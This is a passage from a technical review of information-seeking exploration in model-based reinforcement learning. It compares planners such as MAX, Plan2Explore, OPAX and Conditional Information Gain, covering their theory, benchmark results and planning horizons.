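| | Predictions (metres) | Variance | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 bits |
| Ramp, before the attempt | 2, 3, 7 | 7 | 1.27 bits |
| Ramp, after retraining | 3.0, 3.2, 3.7 | 0.13 | 0.22 bits |

Both scores rank the three cases in the same order, but they respond differently to an extreme prediction. If the third network had predicted 70 metres instead of 7, the variance would have been 1,519, while the divergence would still have been 1.27 bits. The divergence depends on how well an observation could distinguish the networks, and 7 metres is already far enough from 2 and 3 to set the third network apart. A variance reward can therefore send the agent toward places where one network makes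 an extreme prediction.

### Planning a whole sequence of actions

In *Receding Horizon Curiosity*, Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019) objected that MAX solves an entire reinforcement learning problem just to take a few exploratory steps. Their agent has no policy. Before each episode, it searches for one sequence of 100 or more actions. It then carries out the whole sequence without corrections and updates its model.

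The model is simple enough that it doesn't need an ensemble. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of wave-shaped functions of the current state and action, and it holds a Gaussian belief over the weights, which can be updated exactly with Bayes' rule. Schultheis and colleagues find the best action sequence by trajectory optimisation, which adjusts the actions and the predicted path together until the score stops improving. To simplify the search, they track only the average predicted path and ignore the spread of outcomes around it.

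They tested two scores. *Uncertainty sampling* adds up the variance of the predictions along the path, using the agent's initial beliefs. *Expected variance reduction* calculates how uncertain the agent would be about the weights after the whole trajectory, so it accounts for the agent learning less from a second visit than from the first. The agent can calculate this in advance because, in this kind of model, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the path goes and not on what the agent observes there.

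Looking ahead this way takes a lot of computing time. Expected variance reduction was practical only on the smallest problem, driving an underpowered car out of a valley. A full run there took about an hour and a half, compared with about two minutes for uncertainty sampling and nine and a half hours for MAX.

### Searching at every step

Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022) used online planning on a real robot arm in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*. The arm had to balance a ball on its fingertip and push it up a tilted table to a target at an unknown position. The arm's controller uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the highest-scoring ones and samples new sequences close to them. Each sequence's score is its expected task reward plus a weighted term for expected information gain.

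An ensemble of five networks predicts both the ball's movement and the reward, so finding out where the reward lies also counts as information. To estimate the gain, the program picks one network, simulates an entire sequence with it, and compares how probable the whole trajectory is under that network and under the others. The method needs so much computation that the arm makes only four decisions a second.

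Planners can apply the same idea to explicit rules instead of neural networks. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a planner that keeps the few most probable sets of rules about what each action does. It simulates trajectories under rules sampled from these candidates and weights the information available in each state by the probability of reaching it.

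Joseph and colleagues keep Plan2Explore's ensemble and its trained policy, but change the reward. From the disagreement at each imagined step, they subtract the part that earlier steps of the same rollout already account for. A second step into the same uncertain corridor gets little reward, while a step into a different one keeps most of its reward. They also add an estimate of the noise, so that disagreement much smaller than the noise hardly counts. To get around the limit of $\log M$, they summarise the disagreement between any two steps as a single number. The result is no longer a strict upper bound on information gain, but a single observation can no longer use up all the available reward.

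### Optimism and a guarantee

None of these designs comes with a proof that the agent will learn its whole environment. As a partial result, Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain reward shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth and the data can reveal it. But the rate they derive is for passive or random sampling and does not depend on how well the agent plans.

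Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, prove a result about the planner itself. They consider a system whose next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus random noise. Their agent, OPAX, learns a model that gives a best guess $\mu$ for the next state and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n$ around it. They show that the information from an episode of $T$ steps is at most

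$$\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{n,j}^2(x_t,u_t)}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $j$ runs over the numbers that make up the state, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. OPAX plans to make this sum as large as possible. In effect, it looks for places where its uncertainty is large compared with the noise.

To predict where its actions will lead, OPAX needs the very function it is trying to learn. MAX draws a random network at each step, and many other planners trust the best guess. OPAX plans optimistically, by choosing the outcomes as well as the actions:

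$$\hat x_{t+1}=\mu(\hat x_t,u_t)+\beta\,\sigma_n(\hat x_t,u_t)\,\eta_t+w_t$$

The noise is $w_t$, and $\beta$ sets the width of the range of plausible outcomes. The planner chooses a value of $\eta_t$ between −1 and 1 for each number in the state, which amounts to picking the most informative outcome consistent with the data.

Suppose an unexplored room lies at the top of the ramp. The robot's best guess is that its motor is too weak to make the climb, but the data do not rule out success. A planner that relies on the best guess finds no route to the room. OPAX plans as if the climb will work, so the robot tries it. If the robot rolls back down, it has still learned about the ramp, and the next plan will be less optimistic there.

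The guarantee applies when the model is a Gaussian process, a method that represents beliefs about a whole function and gives an exact uncertainty at every point. After $N$ episodes, the largest uncertainty that any policy could expect to meet is at most of the order of

$$\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes could provide about a function of the assumed kind. For very smooth functions, $\gamma_N$ grows so slowly that the bound shrinks to zero. Sukhija and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty then vanishes at every combination of state and action that the agent can reach within $T$ steps.

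The proof assumes that the Gaussian process can represent the true function, that the function's irregularity is bounded, and that the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. For a wider family of noise distributions, the bound contains $\beta_N$ raised to the power $T$, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues have only a more general bound, which requires that the model's estimated uncertainty reliably covers its errors and depends on a complexity measure that nobody has bounded in the worst case. The guarantee therefore does not extend to MAX or Plan2Explore. When Sukhija and colleagues ran OPAX with an ensemble of neural networks on a simulated pendulum, the uncertainty did shrink.

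*SOMBRL* (2025) showed that pure exploration in this setting does not need optimism, which Sukhija and colleagues had considered crucial to their theory. If an agent plans with its best guess and seeks out uncertainty, its bound also shrinks, at a rate of $\sqrt{\Gamma_N^3/N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ is a similar measure of how hard the function is to learn.

Optimism can also be dangerous on a real machine, because the planner assumes that risky manoeuvres will turn out well. *ActSafe* (2024) keeps OPAX's optimistic search but lets the planner choose only among policies in a safe set, which expands as the agent learns. Its guarantee covers only the part of the environment the agent can explore without leaving that set.

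## Does planning improve exploration in experiments?

In most published tests, agents that plan toward information learn their environment in fewer real steps than reactive agents. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage comes from planning, because the planning agents often differ in other ways too, such as having a better novelty score, a learning algorithm that needs less data, or far more training. The most informative experiments change one factor at a time.

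### A chain with scrambled controls

Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on the chain of 50 states with its partly reversed controls. The agent starts next to the left end and returns there after every 59 steps. To explore the whole chain, it has to try both actions in every state, which makes 100 transitions. Random movement rarely takes it to the far end, and the chance of getting there falls exponentially as the chain gets longer.

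The experiment compared MAX with two reactive methods, both built on DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a table of scores. One received a bonus the first time it made each transition, based on a perfect record of past transitions, which is the best case for such a method. The other, Bootstrapped DQN, kept ten sets of scores and followed one of them, chosen at random, in each episode, so it would sometimes try an action that any one of the ten overrated. After three episodes of random movement and about 12 more of planning (about 900 steps in total), MAX had explored every transition in the chain, in the median of 100 runs. The two DQN methods had explored 40% after 60 episodes, or about 3,500 steps.

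Shyam and colleagues tried about 4,300 combinations of settings for the bonus agent and 2,100 for Bootstrapped DQN, but only 800 for MAX, so poor tuning does not explain the gap. MAX still explored the chain, though more slowly, when one state near the start behaved at random.

But the test does not isolate the effect of planning. The competing agents had no world model and were also trying to earn the chain's task reward, most of which lies at the right-hand end, so they had less reason to try every transition. The chain is also easy to model. MAX's networks predicted every transition correctly within 20 episodes, so MAX was then searching in a nearly exact copy of its environment.

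### Taking the planning away

A second set of experiments comes closer to a test of planning itself. In Ant Maze, a simulated four-legged robot explores a U-shaped corridor. In Half Cheetah, a simulated runner moves in a flat, two-dimensional world. Shyam and colleagues compared MAX with four other agents:

- JDRX, the reactive copy of MAX with the same networks and the same score.
- A reactive agent rewarded for prediction error.
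- A planner that seeks variance among imagined trajectories, a score that mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.
- An agent that acts at random.

MAX reached the far end of the maze within 40 episodes (12,000 steps), when the reactive agents were only about halfway. The variance planner also beat both reactive agents, but MAX was noticeably quicker. So planning helped with both scores, and MAX's score worked better than variance.

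On Half Cheetah, Shyam and colleagues tested how useful the collected data were. After every 2,000 steps of exploration, they trained the networks on everything the agent had gathered, trained a policy for running or flipping inside those networks, and measured how well the policy did in the simulator, averaging over eight runs. Data from random movement were good enough for running. Flipping needed directed exploration, and the planners reached higher performance on it sooner than the reactive agents.

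JDRX lacks only MAX's phase of imagined practice, but most of MAX's training happens in that phase. Each time the agents start a new policy, both train it for 100 steps on stored experience, and only MAX then continues training on imagined rollouts. Because JDRX's policy starts from scratch and trains so briefly, it may be undertrained. The result shows that long training on imagined steps beats short training on stored steps, but not how well a reactive agent would do if it trained on stored steps for as long.

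No agent, MAX included, could use its model to carry out tasks in Ant Maze after exploring it, even with larger networks and longer training. Shyam and colleagues attributed this to difficulties such as small prediction errors that build up over a long plan. They therefore measured only how much of the maze each agent had visited. The same models had been good enough to guide exploration, perhaps because MAX planned only 50 steps ahead and replanned every 25.

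Plou, Murillo and Martinez-Cantin (2024), in *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, reused the Half Cheetah test with ways of estimating uncertainty that take less computation. The planners again clearly beat random movement and a reactive agent rewarded for prediction error. They then tried a simulated robot arm that had to press a button or push a block to a target. With fewer than 2,000 steps of exploration data, the planners' policies did about as well as a policy trained directly on the task for 200,000 steps. More exploration after that barely improved them, so the arm results are better evidence for learning inside a model than for exploring well. Because the reactive agent used a different score, neither test separates the effect of planning from the effect of the score.

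### Plan2Explore, task by task

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a pendulum, a hopper and a walker. They ran each experiment three times, and a perfect score was 1,000. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps without task reward and then attempted each task zero-shot. They compared it with Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout its own 3.5 million steps.

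Averaged over the 20 tasks, Plan2Explore scored 564 and Dreamer scored 695. An agent that explored by prediction-error curiosity scored 489, and one that moved at random scored 342. Plan2Explore got 81% of Dreamer's score without knowing the task in advance.

To measure what planning adds, Sekar and colleagues built a "retrospective" version of Plan2Explore. It uses the same disagreement reward but cannot plan to visit states more than one step away from those in its stored data. They ran it on eight tasks chosen for features such as rare rewards and the need to plan far ahead.

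| Task (zero-shot score) | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Retrospective | Random | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 280 | 220 | 111 | 107 | 408 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 760 | 747 | 701 | 516 | 856 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, rare reward | 603 | 325 | 181 | 95 | 790 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 9 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 41 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 1 | 17 | 829 |
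| Reacher, easy | 531 | 416 | 231 | 229 | 544 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 889 | 539 | 766 | 966 |
| Average of the eight | 637 | 442 | 227 | 218 | 702 |

Plan2Explore beat the retrospective version on all eight tasks, usually by a wide margin. This is strong evidence that looking further ahead helps this agent, but weaker evidence against reactive exploration in general, because the retrospective version was hardly better than random movement, and worse on two tasks. Sekar and colleagues call that version only "somewhat similar" to a Q-learning agent. A well-built reactive agent might have done much better.

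The curiosity agent plans too, although its name suggests a reactive agent. Ordinary curiosity has no world model and could not attempt a task zero-shot, so Sekar and colleagues rebuilt it inside the same agent as Plan2Explore. Its reward is the world model's training error, which can be computed only for real steps, so an additional network learns to predict that reward for imagined ones. The comparison with Plan2Explore is therefore between two ways of scoring imagined steps, prediction error and disagreement. Even with prediction error, the cruder score, the curiosity agent averaged nearly twice as much as the retrospective version. On these tasks, long imagined rollouts seem to have mattered more than the choice between the two scores.

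Plan2Explore's lead disappears on the other 12 tasks, on which Sekar and colleagues did not run the retrospective version. Among the agents that explored without rewards, Plan2Explore came first on two tasks, curiosity on six and random movement on four. Their average scores were 515 for Plan2Explore, 521 for curiosity and 425 for random movement. On the hardest task with a simulated finger, random movement scored 464, Plan2Explore 271 and Dreamer 436. On walking with a four-legged body, Plan2Explore scored 183, curiosity 368 and Dreamer 921.

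Plan2Explore beat curiosity on 12 of the 20 tasks. If the two methods were equally likely to win each task, Plan2Explore would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time. Half of the gap between their average scores comes from the pendulum task. Sekar and colleagues write that their agent "almost matches" Dreamer, which is true on the pendulum and walking tasks but not with the four-legged body.

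The few-shot test used the same eight tasks. Each agent explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for another 150,000. Plan2Explore averaged 644, close to the 700 that Dreamer reached with task rewards for all 1.15 million steps. Curiosity averaged 538, the retrospective version 259 and random exploration 155. Curiosity scored higher than Plan2Explore on the reacher and the walker. On the hopper, Plan2Explore scored 307 and Dreamer 163, which suggests that Dreamer explored too little while training on the task reward.

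### One model for several tasks

Sekar and colleagues used the cheetah to test how well a model carries over to new tasks. They let Dreamer collect data while it learned to run forward, then used that data to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer ran forward well but could not run backward, and it did no better on the three new tasks than an agent trained on random movement. Plan2Explore, which had explored without a goal, did well on all four tasks.

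Sukhija and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 when they tested OPAX, the optimistic planner. H-UCRL, which was trained on specific tasks, did as well as OPAX on those tasks but much worse on new ones. These results are good evidence that data collected for one task produce a narrow model. They don't show that an agent has to plan to collect broader data, because neither test included a reactive, curious explorer.

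In OPAX's other experiments, Sukhija and colleagues gave three planners the same kind of uncertainty reward. OPAX planned optimistically, the second planner used its model's best guess, and the third sampled from its model ensemble. In most experiments, run with ten random seeds, all three learned much better models than random movement did, and OPAX did about as well as the better of the other two. When the model was an ensemble of neural networks, OPAX reduced its uncertainty about a pendulum slightly faster than the other planners. On a simulated arm with four blocks, whose state has 58 numbers, OPAX matched the best existing planner at picking and placing, throwing and flipping, though with only three seeds. The optimism that the proof relied on therefore brought little practical gain.

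### The same bonus with and without planning

In 2025, Caron and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of planning from that of the reward. Their agent, PTS-BE, generalizes MAX and Plan2Explore. It trains its policy on imagined rollouts and can estimate expected information gain with several kinds of model. They also gave the same reward to a reactive agent, but only for steps it had already taken.

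Their first test was a noisy version of the underpowered car in a valley, with 20 runs of 1,000 steps. The reactive agent never reached the top, whether its reward was expected information gain or the total entropy of its predictions. PTS-BE with expected information gain reached it in 17 runs when the noise was constant and in 18 when the noise varied with the car's position and speed. Planning toward total entropy succeeded in only about half the runs. To succeed reliably in this test, the agent needed both planning and a score that ignores noise. The runs were very short, however. Caron and colleagues expect that reactive agents would need many more steps to explore as much, so the test measures how quickly agents explore, not what reactive agents can eventually find.

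In four simulated mazes, they also tried planning without a bonus for information, which gives all four combinations.

| | No information bonus | Information bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learns from real steps | Soft actor-critic alone | Soft actor-critic with bonus |
| Policy learns from imagined steps | Planner seeking only the goal | PTS-BE |

The agent gets a reward only when it touches the goal. PTS-BE generally found the goal in the fewest steps, with a small lead in an open maze and a much larger one in mazes with turns and obstacles. The benefit came from combining planning with the bonus. Planning without the bonus brought little improvement, which makes sense because a planner that has never found a reward has nothing to plan toward.

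Two further tests gave similar results. On a 50-state chain without scrambled controls, PTS-BE beat reactive agents that used Pathak's curiosity and *VIME*'s information gain. It did almost as well with an ensemble as with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty estimates are more exact. In two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, over ten runs, PTS-BE was the only agent to reach the goal in both. The agents also received a steady reward to encourage walking, so they were not exploring for information alone. Caron and colleagues report an average time to the goal of 7.3 steps in the small maze and 15.2 in the large one. The unit is unclear, but if a step means one movement of the robot's joints, that is too few to cross a maze.

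### When every rival plans

More recent comparisons often test each reward with the same planning agent. *InDRiVE* does this in simulated driving, where disagreement, Pathak's curiosity and RND share the same world model, stored data and training budget. This design compares the rewards fairly, but it cannot show what planning adds because every agent plans.

The largest such test here is by Joseph and colleagues. They compared their reward, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), which discounts repeated uncertainty within a rollout, with Plan2Explore's disagreement, RND, Pathak's curiosity and three other rewards. Each reward was tested on 12 tasks, with five seeds each, inside a later version of Dreamer that imagines 15 steps ahead. The agents never received a task reward. The study measured how often an agent happened to reach the goal in small grid worlds with doors and keys, and the share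 of places or object arrangements it had tried in the robot tasks.

CIG had the best overall score and an estimated chance of at least 79% of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task. In a row of seven rooms, it reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. Its lead was also large when a robot arm had to rearrange three cubes, a task in which consecutive steps tend to probe the same gap in the model. When Joseph and colleagues removed the discount, the agent explored a maze more slowly. Counting the same uncertainty several times, as Plan2Explore does, therefore measurably slows exploration.

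There were tasks in which simpler rewards won:

- In a maze with blocked doors and hidden keys, a reward called APT, which favours variety in the states visited, led to about twice as many successes as CIG.
- On a puzzle with nine buttons, CIG, APT and Pathak's curiosity ended up about level, and Plan2Explore came behind all three.
- On a table with a drawer, a window and buttons, RND and Plan2Explore both tried everything before CIG did.
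- In the four-legged robot's maze, Pathak's curiosity did about as well as Plan2Explore.

The ranking changed when Joseph and colleagues added a distraction, such as a floor that changes colour at random whenever the agent performs a certain useless action. In the three grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore still reached the goal with any regularity. The success of APT and similar rewards therefore depends on unusual sights being worth finding. In the button puzzle with the distraction, however, a reward that multiplies Plan2Explore's disagreement by a penalty for repetition beat CIG, and Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

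*EpicWorldModel* (2026) reports a smaller test that kept the planner but removed the exploration term from its score for candidate plans. The agent plans online through a large maze, using images. Without the exploration term, its success rate fell by 6 or 7 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for a difference of that size.

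### Few runs, simulated bodies and extra computation

Three runs are enough to trust a gap as large as the pendulum's, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and the retrospective version scored 1, but too few to tell whether the difference between 760 and 747 on the cart-pole is real. Sekar and colleagues note that their curves varied little from run to run, which is some reassurance, but they don't report a measure of spread for scores on individual tasks.

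Who builds the rival agent matters at least as much. MAX had beaten every rival in its own paper, but Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it to camera images to include it in their comparison. On the eight tasks in the table, the adapted version averaged 172 zero-shot, below the 218 of random movement, although it scored 749 on the pendulum. The result may reflect the difficulty of images or the quality of the adaptation, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Joseph and colleagues used their rivals' published default settings, which is even-handed, but many of those settings had been chosen for agents without a world model.

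Nearly all the comparisons are based on the number of steps in the environment and leave out computation. In Plou and colleagues' measurements, training MAX's 32 networks took 123 seconds, compared with 34 and 40 seconds for two faster methods that did at least as well. Each of Joseph and colleagues' 420 runs took about 20 hours on a graphics card, mostly because of the world model. A reactive agent with no model could use the same computing time to take many more steps, and in a simulator each step takes little computation. Caron and colleagues recommend planning where real steps are hard to collect and say that simpler bonuses may be enough where data are easy to collect.

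Every result in this section comes from a simulator, so the published advantage in steps is best established in simulation, where saving steps is least useful. Steps are harder to collect on a real robot, which wears out, falls over and needs someone to put it back at the start. A real robot also drifts from its model in ways that a simulator with a little added noise does not reproduce.

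## How far ahead do these agents look?

The version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step beyond its stored data did hardly better than random movement, so looking further ahead clearly helped. But an agent that plans 50 steps ahead can still be short-sighted if it ignores how its beliefs will change as it gathers information. A step that looks valuable now may be worth little by the time the agent reaches it.

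### The ideal plan

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out what an agent should do to learn as much as possible in a given number of steps. The value of an action is its immediate expected information gain plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. That situation includes both where the agent then is and what it then believes. With $\tau$ steps left, the value is

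$$q^{\tau}(h,a)=\bar g(a\mid h)+\sum_o p(o\mid h,a)\,\max_{a'}\,q^{\tau-1}(hao,a')$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's past actions and observations, $a$ is the action it is considering, and $o$ is an observation that might follow. $\bar g(a\mid h)$ is the expected information gain from $a$ alone, and $hao$ is the history with $a$ and $o$ added. The history determines the agent's beliefs, so each later value in the formula uses the beliefs the agent would hold by then. With one step left, only the first term remains, and the agent picks the action with the largest immediate gain. Sun and colleagues prove that no policy gains more information on average than one that follows this formula.

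The maximum sits inside the sum over observations, so the agent can see what happens before it chooses its next action. Suppose a robot has time to visit only one wing of a building. A laboratory is equally likely to be in the east or the west wing and offers an experiment that yields 3 bits, while the other wing offers nothing. A sign in the lobby shows where the laboratory is. If the robot reads the sign and then follows it, it gains 4 bits, 1 from the sign and 3 from the experiment. If it commits in advance to reading the sign and then going east, it expects 1 bit plus half of 3, or 2.5. Going straight east also yields an expected 2.5 bits, because the robot finds out where the laboratory is when it arrives. A planner that compares only fixed sequences of actions therefore gives no extra value to reading the sign.

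### Gains that add up only on average

In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from separate steps add up. Sun and colleagues show that information gains add up only in expectation. Suppose the robot's first push opens the storeroom door, which moves its beliefs from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, a gain of 0.53 bits. The robot then pushes again.

| Result of the second push | Probability | The two gains added together | Gain measured from the start |
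|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.82 | 0.63 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Door stays shut | 0.18 | 1.27 bits | 0 bits |
| Average | | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits |

If the door stays shut, the robot's beliefs return to 0.5 and 0.5. Its two gains sum to 1.27 bits, yet it knows no more about the door than when it began. On average, though, the sum of the separate gains equals the overall gain. An agent that is still planning works only with averages, so it can add the expected gains.

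Sun and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the gains from each draw rose steadily, while the gain measured from the start went up and down, and the two ended up far apart. An agent rewarded for each gain after it occurs, as Storck's was, can therefore collect a total reward on any one run that differs widely from how much it has learned.

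### The cost of the ideal and a shortcut

To compute the ideal value exactly, the agent has to consider every possible sequence of actions and observations. With $n_a$ actions and $n_o$ possible observations, the work of looking $\tau$ steps ahead grows in proportion to $(n_a n_o)^\tau$. A robot with four actions and two possible results for each would have to examine about 33,000 branches for five steps and about a billion for ten.

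Sun and colleagues therefore propose planning with fixed beliefs. The agent calculates the expected gain of every action in every state from its present beliefs, then treats these numbers as if they were an ordinary reward that never changes:

$$\tilde q(s,a)=\bar g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\,\tilde q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ a possible next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Both sides of the equation use the same beliefs. Dynamic programming, a standard method for equations of this form, solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The agent takes one step, updates its beliefs and solves the equation again.

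Sun and colleagues also prove when this shortcut comes close to the ideal. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states and counts how often each action in each state has led to each result. Let $c$ be the total for the least-tried action in any state, including any counts built into the agent's initial beliefs. The gap between the two values is at most of the order of $1/c^2$, while the values shrink more slowly, at about $1/c$, so their ratio approaches 1 as $c$ grows. The proof assumes that an agent moving at random could get from any state to any other.

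One more observation barely changes the beliefs of an agent that has tried everything a hundred times, so treating those beliefs as fixed does little harm. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start, when the agent has the most to learn.

### Two clusters and a corridor

Sun and colleagues tested the shortcut in a world of 60 states, where a corridor of 50 states joined two clusters of five. The states within each cluster were densely connected, with random transitions among them. The agent had two actions, which moved it deterministically along the corridor. Its initial beliefs amounted to a single count for each action, so the guarantee gave almost no assurance at first.

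They compared four agents and showed one typical run of 4,000 steps for each:

- The random agent had trouble getting through the corridor.
- An agent that used Q-learning, with the information gain of each step as its reward, never left the first cluster.
- A greedy agent, which always chose the action with the largest immediate expected gain, travelled back and forth between the clusters.
- The planner with fixed beliefs also travelled back and forth, and it gained information fastest, especially early on.

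The Q-learning agent stayed in the cluster because a move into the corridor always has the same result. After a few attempts, that move yielded almost no information, so the agent came to value it less than moves inside the cluster. The greedy agent probably crossed because, in each corridor state, the action with the less certain result is the one it has tried less often, so it never settles into avoiding one direction.

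The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on single runs. It also doesn't include an agent that follows the ideal, which would be impossible to compute over so many steps. It therefore supports planning ahead but doesn't measure how much the agent loses by holding its beliefs fixed.

Little and Sommer compared a random agent, a greedy agent and a planner that looked ten steps ahead, also with fixed beliefs, and averaged the results over 200 random worlds of each of three kinds. In mazes, the greedy agent learned no faster than the random one, while the planner learned much faster. In small worlds where any action could lead to any state, moving at random was already about as good as possible. In the third kind, where each action could lead to one, two or three states, the greedy agent did better than the random one, and the planner did moderately better still.

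Little and Sommer explain part of the difference by measuring how much an action still affects the agent's state several steps later. This effect was much greater in the mazes than in the densely connected worlds. Looking ahead can help only where actions have such lasting effects.

### A lever and a door

An invented example shows how the ways of planning differ. A robot stands beside a lever. The first pull is worth 0.4 bits, and each later pull is worth half as much as the one before, whatever the result. A door lies four steps away along a corridor that the robot already knows perfectly, so the walk teaches it nothing. Pushing the door as the fifth step is worth 1 bit, but only the first time.

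| How the robot plans | Value of pulling the lever | Value of heading for the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.4 bits | 0 bits | Lever |
| Five steps ahead, fixed beliefs | 5 × 0.4 = 2 bits | 1 bit | Lever |
| Five steps ahead, updated beliefs | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.775 bits | 1 bit | Door |

The planner with fixed beliefs looks just as many steps ahead as the planner with updated beliefs, and its model includes the door. It chooses the lever because it counts the expected information gain from the first pull five times.

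This mistake matters more when the robot has little time. If it has only five steps, one pull leaves too few to reach the door, and it gains 0.775 bits instead of 1. If it has longer and always plans five steps ahead, it soon corrects itself. After one pull, another pull is worth 0.2 bits, so the robot expects 1 bit from five more pulls, the same as from the door. After two pulls, it expects only 0.5 bits from five more, so it leaves. It pushes the door on its seventh step, for a total of 1.6 bits, the most any plan could gain in seven steps. Replanning corrects much of the error from planning with fixed beliefs, provided the robot updates its beliefs often.

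The one-step agent never leaves the lever, because another pull always has some expected information gain and the first step towards the door has none. In Sun's corridor, by contrast, the greedy agent never became completely certain where a move would lead, so every step kept some expected information gain.

### What MAX and Plan2Explore assume

Both agents plan with fixed beliefs. In MAX, the networks don't change during a search or a round of policy training, so in the 50-state chain the agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states. Shyam and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation leaves out how training on some transitions changes the value of the rest.

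The overcounting can be large. With three networks, the agent can learn at most 1.58 bits in total, but each step of a plan can score that much, so a loop of ten steps could score up to 15.8 bits.

Frequent retraining limited the damage in the chain. The networks nearly always agreed about transitions in their training data, so the agent had little reason to repeat a loop soon after trying it. This helps explain how MAX could plan such loops and still explore the whole chain. With the simulated robots, MAX retrained only every 25 steps, so they could act on outdated values for longer.

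Sekar and colleagues derive Plan2Explore's reward starting from the information that a whole future trajectory would give about the best model, but the reward scores each step as if the agent learned nothing from the others. The agent also collects 1,000-step episodes between rounds of training. In the lever example, such an agent would make all five pulls before its values changed.

### Subtracting what the plan already covers

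The reward that Joseph and colleagues call Conditional Information Gain targets this double counting. For any two steps $j$ and $t$ of an imagined rollout, the program takes each network's deviation from the average prediction at step $j$ and at step $t$, multiplies the two deviations and averages the products over the networks. The result, $K_{jt}$, is large when the networks that stray from the average at one step stray in the same direction at the other, which suggests that both steps probe the same gap in the model. $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$, the signal that Plan2Explore uses. The reward is

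$$r_t=\log\Big(K_{tt}+\nu-\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\big(K_{<t}+\nu I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t\Big)$$

where $\nu$ is an estimate of the noise, $\mathbf{k}_t$ lists the values of $K_{jt}$ for all earlier steps, $K_{<t}$ holds the values for pairs of earlier steps, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for.

If the disagreement at an uncertain junction is 9 and the noise is 1, the quantity inside the logarithm is 10 on the first visit in a rollout. On a second, identical visit it is 10 − 81/10 = 1.9, and on a third it is 1.47. It can never fall below the noise level of 1. For a visit to an unrelated junction with the same disagreement, it is still 10. Plan2Explore would give all these visits the same reward.

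The method therefore removes most of the double counting within a rollout, but it does not make the agent an ideal planner. The networks train only on real transitions, so nothing in a rollout changes their predictions. The reward accounts for how much less a repeated step would teach, but the imagined robot never updates its beliefs about the environment, so it can't use what it has found out to make later choices. The subtraction also restarts with each new 15-step rollout.

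Joseph and colleagues measured how much disagreement the subtraction removes in the maze with the four-legged robot. After about 2.4 million training steps, earlier steps in the rollout accounted for 10 to 25% of the disagreement at the steps with the most left to learn, and for almost none elsewhere. That share is modest, but the agent explored more slowly without the subtraction. Summarising each pair of steps as a single number mattered more, because without it the agent stopped, early in training, reaching new parts of the maze.

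Schultheis and colleagues compared their two scores on the underpowered car. The agent learned faster with the score that counts the uncertainty remaining after the whole path than with the one that holds beliefs fixed, but both produced the best model their method allowed within 20 episodes. The researchers concluded that the simpler, fixed-belief score offered the better trade-off. Even the score that counts remaining uncertainty falls short of the ideal, because the planner assumes that each observation will match its average prediction. It can predict that its uncertainty will shrink, but it can't take into account that an observation might surprise it.

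### Fifteen steps and the critic beyond them

The planners differ widely in how many steps they imagine and in how often they learn from what has happened.

| Planner | Steps imagined at a time | Allows for learning along the way | Real steps between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little and Sommer | 10 | No | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues, shortcut | No fixed limit, but discounted | No | 1 |
| MAX, simulated robots | 50 | No | 25 |
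| Plan2Explore, as Joseph and colleagues ran it | 15 | No | 100 |
| Conditional Information Gain | 15 | Partly | 100 |
| Schultheis and colleagues, remaining uncertainty | Up to 130 | Partly | One episode, up to 130 |

An agent with no fixed limit on how far ahead it plans needs a discount factor, because the total information it expects to gain can be infinite. For example, if it keeps tossing a coin of unknown bias, the total it expects to learn about the bias grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of tosses. Sun and colleagues prove that discounting makes the total finite in any world with finitely many states and actions. They also describe a world where the amount to learn grows so fast that even the discounted total is infinite.

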